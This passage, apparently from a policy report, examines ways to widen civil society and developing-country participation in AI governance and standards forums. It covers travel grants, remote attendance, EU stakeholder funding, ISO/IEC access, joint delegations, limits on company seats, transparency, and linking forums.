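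ICANN then redesigned the fellowships, with new selection criteria, better preparation and mentors from the community. In a survey of recent fellows, 84% of respondents were still involved, ICANN (2022) reports. This doesn't prove that the redesign worked, because the earlier survey went back ten years and some of the newer fellows had started less than a year before. Eight of the 72 people who took part had drafted or helped to lead policy reports, but some of them might have become active without a fellowship. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would help to settle this. ICANN has many rejected applicants to study, having received 319 applications for 40 places at its Mumbai meeting, according to CADE's *ICANN selects 40 global participants for ICANN85 Fellowship in Mumbai*.

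The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) also pays for some participants. According to the IGF's *About Participant Funding*, anyone it has funded before must submit a report. The rules favor people who already contribute and those who need only part of their costs covered, such as the airfare. This lets the budget fund more people, but it puts groups that can't pay for a hotel at a disadvantage.

A travel grant leaves a small group to pay for staff time, which can cost more than the travel. If an employee costs $60,000 a year and works 220 days, the 60 days that one forum takes in the earlier worked example would cost about $16,000 in salary, while three trips at ICANN's average price would cost about $10,000.

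The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards, has moved away from travel grants. Between 2004 and 2015 its trust fund supported more than 2,300 participants from developing countries and countries in transition to a market economy, and trained more than 1,200 people, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*. The successor fund strengthens the national offices and committees that prepare a country's position, and does not currently pay for attendance. It has run 43 projects involving 62 countries. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* credits these projects with greater participation by poorer countries, including in proposing new work. The claim is plausible but comes from the body that runs the program. Widening participation is also easier for governments in Codex than for civil society in AI standards, because governments already have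 the right to take part in Codex and mainly lack preparation.

### Remote attendance

Online meetings have widened attendance. In 2021 a Codex committee on food additives met online with delegates from 85 countries, a record, according to Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Gone virtual and nevertheless been successful!* (2021). Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues (2024) report in *Net Effects*, a study for the British government, that the IGF's largest meeting up to 2023 was in Poland in 2021, where about 7,600 of 10,371 participants took part remotely. They also credit local hubs, where people follow the meeting together, with bringing in more participants from Africa.

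Remote access matters most when a meeting is far away. When the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) met in Argentina, more than 250 people from Asia joined online, a third of all remote participants from Asia across the several meetings covered by *In-Person and Remote Participation Review at IETF* (2018). However, some online participants may be people who used to travel. *Estimating Meetings' Air Flight CO2 Equivalent Emissions* (2022) describes on-site attendance at the IETF as slowly declining while remote attendance grows.

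Attending online does not necessarily make people less committed. In ICANN's later survey, virtual fellows were as likely as in-person fellows to stay involved, but they had joined when many or all of the others were online too. In a hybrid meeting, remote participants miss the informal conversations. One person told Caeiro and colleagues that a 15-minute talk with a senator on the stairs was how they learned what was happening in Mexico's internet policy.

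Online access also doesn't change who has the most reason to attend. Since the pandemic, companies' share of IGF participants has grown and civil society's has fallen. In 2023, companies outnumbered civil society and academia combined for the first time since at least 2016. Remote attendance didn't prevent this shift, though it probably didn't cause it.

### Money without standing

Public funding pays for staff time, which travel grants don't cover. The main example in AI standards is the EU's grants to its four accredited stakeholder groups, whose experts take part in drafting. The groups also have a "right of opinion" in CEN and CENELEC, which lets them formally state whether they support a draft when it goes to public enquiry or a vote. The opinion doesn't count as a vote, and national bodies can ignore it, but they will know the groups' position when they decide.

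*Mapping, analysis and recommendations for greater civil society inclusion in standardisation* (2025), by the environmental group ECOS, explains that none of this applies at the international bodies ISO and IEC. A European group that wants to take part directly must apply to each committee separately, and the committee's national members vote on the application. There is no deadline for handling applications, so a group can miss the chance to comment while it waits. Some committees have rejected applications from ECOS, Small Business Standards and the trade union confederation ETUC. When European and international bodies work on a text in parallel, the groups can comment through the European committee but can't attend the ISO or IEC meetings that decide what to do with the comments.

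Votes from national standards bodies could have got these groups admitted, but more money would not have. ECOS asks European members to support such applications instead of abstaining, which would cost almost nothing. ECOS would benefit from this, but the idea isn't only the applicants' view, since CEN and CENELEC were among the project's supporting members.

ECOS also recommends national funding for civil society and small businesses. This would help smaller groups participate through their own country's standards body, though how much would depend on how open that body is to them. About 57% of European national bodies permanently include representatives of small businesses and civil society in their governing or advisory structures, while 27% have no such measures. But a seat on an advisory board doesn't let a representative take part when engineers draft a test.

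### Sharing the work

Joint delegations cost less than any other way of covering many forums, and small states have used them for decades. The Group of 77 and China speaks for more than a hundred developing countries at the UN. Through it, a government with only two diplomats in Geneva can contribute to a statement that others can't easily ignore. The drawback is that the statement contains only what the members accept. At the first UN Dialogue, for example, the group didn't mention human rights, but Uruguay, one of its members, raised them in its own statement.

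Uruguay's solution works for civil society too. Groups can share a delegate for most clauses and keep the right to speak separately on the few where they disagree. They need time to identify those clauses beforehand, and the forum has to let a second person speak. If it allows only one speaker per delegation, the groups must either pay to send separate delegations or give up speaking for themselves on those clauses.

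A shared calendar could save groups time without any of them having to speak for the others. If ten groups split the 60 days a year that monitoring took in the worked example, each would spend six. But at least one person would have to keep the calendar current, and it couldn't list a summit that doesn't have a host yet.

A permanent secretariat could keep records and tell newcomers when a text is still open to changes. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposed a light secretariat for the UN Dialogue, together with a small reference group of governments, companies, academics, civil society and technical experts. They note that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff. A secretariat funded the same way could disappear if a donor lost interest.

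### Seat limits, disclosure and open drafts

The remedies so far strengthen weaker participants. A forum could instead limit the stronger ones, for example by allowing each company at most two experts per committee. This would go further than W3C's rule of one vote per organization, which doesn't limit how many people a company can send. The effect of such a cap on AI standards is unknown, and a company could get around it by hiring consultants or working through trade associations.

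A forum also can't enforce a limit on company seats unless it knows who works for whom, so at JTC 21 disclosure would have to come first. This would take little effort, since experts could name their employers and clients on a form when they register. ISO already records what kinds of interest take part in its technical bodies, and its figures show that consumers make up less than 1%. According to the European Commission, CEN and CENELEC must also report to it every six months on how they have helped underrepresented groups take part in AI standards. Those reports could include the number of experts from each kind of organization without naming anyone.

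Making minutes and drafts public would let outsiders follow the work without joining, and would let researchers see whose proposals succeed, as they can at the IETF. The European Ombudsman has made suggestions on transparency along these lines. The cost would fall mainly on standards bodies that get part of their income from selling documents. CEN and CENELEC have made a limited exception by giving the four accredited groups online access to standards that are indispensable for applying a draft. The exception doesn't cover international standards, even those adopted as European ones.

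Openness does not always widen participation. A group with no staff to spare gains little from a thousand pages of minutes, and if every remark is public, companies may settle the difficult points privately beforehand.

### Merging forums or linking their agendas

Experienced participants in the Internet Governance Forum value having one place to discuss many subjects. A technical expert from Latin America told Caeiro and colleagues that developing countries lack the people and travel budgets to follow many separate discussions. All 48 interviewees knew the forum well, so they were likely to speak well of it, but the expert's argument applies to any forum that replaces several others.

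Merging forums makes little difference to participation unless it greatly reduces their number. In the worked example, cutting the number of forums from 40 to 20 would lower the labs' share of the seats only from 80% to 67%. A merger can also exclude some participants. If a forum that admits civil society joins one that admits only governments, all participants save on travel costs, but civil society groups can lose their seats.

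Linking forums is easier, because nobody has to give up an institution. The UN held one round of consultations on its Dialogue alongside the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The South Centre reports that this let many representatives of developing countries take part, since they were already there. Location also affects who attends the IGF. In most years the largest group of participants has come from the host's region, as it did when Ethiopia hosted in 2022.

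Camelli and de Mooij propose the most ambitious plan for linking AI forums. They want governments to use the first two UN Dialogues to prepare a global roadmap with six annexes, on subjects from testing advanced models to access to computing power. Bodies such as ISO would keep writing standards, while the UN would map who does what and help countries make their rules compatible. Small delegations would have a single plan to follow, but a poor result in negotiating it would affect them in every forum that adopted it.

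| Proposal | Made by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written submissions and online consultations for the UN Dialogue | Camelli and de Mooij | Adopted for the first session |
| Explicit targets for balance among participants | Camelli and de Mooij | Adopted only loosely: states and stakeholders were to alternate in the thematic sessions |
| A negotiated global roadmap | Camelli and de Mooij | Not adopted: the first session ended with a co-chairs' summary |
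| A lasting framework and coordinating body for the AI summits | Hickok and colleagues | Not adopted: each host still organizes its own summit |
| A review of past summits as Geneva prepares for the next one | South Centre | Still possible before June 2027 |
| Later UN Dialogues in developing countries | South Centre | Undecided: the present mandate ends with the 2027 session in New York |
| Support for civil society applications to ISO and IEC committees | ECOS | A recommendation that national bodies can follow or ignore |

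The UN organizers may have planned the written submissions and consultations anyway. Both were easy to accept because they let more people speak without changing who writes the outcome. A coordinating body for the summits would take some control from the host government, which may explain why no host has created one. Hickok and colleagues also want sessions where governments, companies and civil society deliberate together, and warn that paying for travel and organizing events won't be enough.

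### Objections to wider participation

The EU's record suggests that a forum can consult widely and still work fairly fast if a few people do the drafting, which partly answers the objection that wider participation slows everything down. The code of practice for general-purpose AI involved far more people than JTC 21's first AI Act standard but took nine months, about a quarter of the time. Independent chairs wrote the code after hearing from all the participants, whereas JTC 21's experts had to agree on the wording among themselves. In an emergency even nine months may be too long, and officials will have to act first and consult later.

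Paid participants may also become loyal to whoever pays them. ICANN planned to halve its fellowships to 30 per meeting but settled on 45 after receiving feedback. A message on one of its mailing lists, *Final Proposed FY19 Operating Plan and Budget*, complained that this feedback had come from fellows, who had an interest in a larger program. Such loyalty matters more in a consumer advocate, whom the public relies on to be independent, than in a lab engineer, who also depends on an employer but isn't expected to be neutral. Funders can reduce the risk by committing money for several years and letting others choose the recipients. ICANN has moved some way toward this by letting its community groups appoint members of the selection committee.

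Limiting companies' seats could drive them to other forums. The risk is greatest where the rules are voluntary, because a company that leaves loses little. It is smaller at JTC 21, where a company that leaves loses its say over standards that bring a presumption of compliance with EU law. Companies would have less reason to stay if the EU accepted specifications from many outside organizations, as the Commission proposed in October 2026. A moderate limit would give companies less reason to leave than a ban, because a company with two good engineers in the room can still explain what is wrong with a draft.

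The Commission has warned that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the people who know the systems best. Committees could avoid this by letting these people explain technical matters but not take part in decisions. A lab's engineer could tell a committee that a proposed test takes three weeks and why, then leave the room while the others decide whether to make it compulsory. She would have to name her employer but wouldn't have to give up her job. The remaining members would have to judge whether three weeks was an honest estimate, so the committee would still need independent experts and money to pay them.
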